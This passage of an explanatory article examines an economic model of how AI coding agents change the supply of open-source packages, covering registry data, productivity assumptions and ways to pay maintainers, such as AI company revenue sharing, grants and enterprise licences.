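These are finished products for consumers, so the figures are weak evidence of how many libraries people publish. But they show that cheaper development can lead to more releases without bringing them more users. In the model, developers respond to competition in the opposite way, by keeping weaker projects to themselves.

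A fall in the cost of sharing, τ, would better explain what happened in the app stores. If an agent writes the description, sets up the tests and publishes the result, developers have less reason to hold back a mediocre project. In the model's equation, halving τ doubles the number of shared packages. In the long-run case, that would leave 60% as many packages as before AI instead of 30%, though the extra ones would be of lower quality.

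Library registries don't yet show the long-run decline either. Malo and colleagues found that growth in new Python and Rust packages accelerated after coding agents arrived. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* counts npm packages by month of creation, excluding those with fewer than 100 weekly downloads, and dates a change driven by AI tools to January 2026. Automated downloads can easily push a package past that threshold, however. The model gives no timetable, so maintainers' lost income could still reduce the supply later.

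#### How productive AI has to be

The model's prediction also depends heavily on how productivity is measured, as the GitHub results show. The value of θ comes from experiments, mostly with early tools, in which AI raised productivity by 26–56%. If AI instead made packages 2.8 times as useful, in line with the 180% rise in commits, users in the model would be 29% better off in the long run, even with 70% fewer packages. If it made them only 1.3 times as useful, in line with the rise in releases, users would be about 46% worse off.

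Neither figure directly measures how useful packages are, and the first would violate the model's assumption that θ is larger than σ. But the range includes both a large gain and a large loss, so the 64% in the main example is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

### Paying maintainers

Even without AI, developers in the model produce too few packages because they receive only a small part of the value they create. Users get an estimated 1,000 times as much value as developers spend, so replacing the reward that AI removes would cost little compared with what users gain. The hard part is collecting the money and deciding who should get it.

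#### Payments from AI companies

Koren and colleagues favour what they call "Spotify for open source", in which AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use. Coding tools can already detect which packages they import. In the example with 70% AI use, each AI user would have to generate about 84% as much revenue for maintainers as a direct user to keep entry at its old level. About 35% would be enough to keep users from being worse off.

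The closest thing to a trial was a proposal Whitacre had made a couple of years earlier for an open source charge on the invoices of large cloud providers. He discussed it with a couple of companies, but it didn't get beyond talks, which convinced him that getting companies to coordinate is hard even when the technology is simple. AI companies have sponsored individual projects, including Tailwind, but those payments aren't based on use.

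A payment for each import could also encourage displacement. If an AI company owes money whenever its agent uses a date library but nothing when the agent writes a date parser, it has a reason to train the agent to write more code itself. Generated code leaves no import to count, so the maintainers of packages whose code or ideas the model learned from would not be paid for that use. Payments per download would be easier to exploit, because a maintainer could split one package into ten or have a script install it repeatedly. A flat levy on AI subscriptions would not give companies a reason to bypass packages, though someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

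#### Grants and sponsorship

Open source already receives grants and sponsorship. GitHub Sponsors lets people pay maintainers directly, companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay them, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund spends public money on important software. Whitacre, who is involved in the Pledge and the newer Open Source Endowment, says grants and sponsorship suit open source better than selling products through documentation.

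This money doesn't depend on visits to a website, so it protects maintainers from the loss in the model. But if AI users contributed nothing, at least 84% of the reward would have to come from such sources to keep entry at its old level. Koren and colleagues judge that current funding falls well short of that in many parts of open source. Whitacre quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that contributions will ever be high enough unless a tax forces them.

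Grants also favour projects that funders have heard of. They suit a widely used encryption library better than a new package by an unknown developer, but the model is about that developer's decision to publish.

#### Enterprise licences

Companies have sold licences and support for open source software for decades, and large businesses made up more than 69% of the market for open source services in 2022. A company that pays for guaranteed support will usually keep paying even if AI agents install the package instead of its programmers.

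AI could reduce this income too. Malo and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much money vendors lost, and purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment. Support contracts and hosted services are probably safer, but most small libraries have neither to sell.
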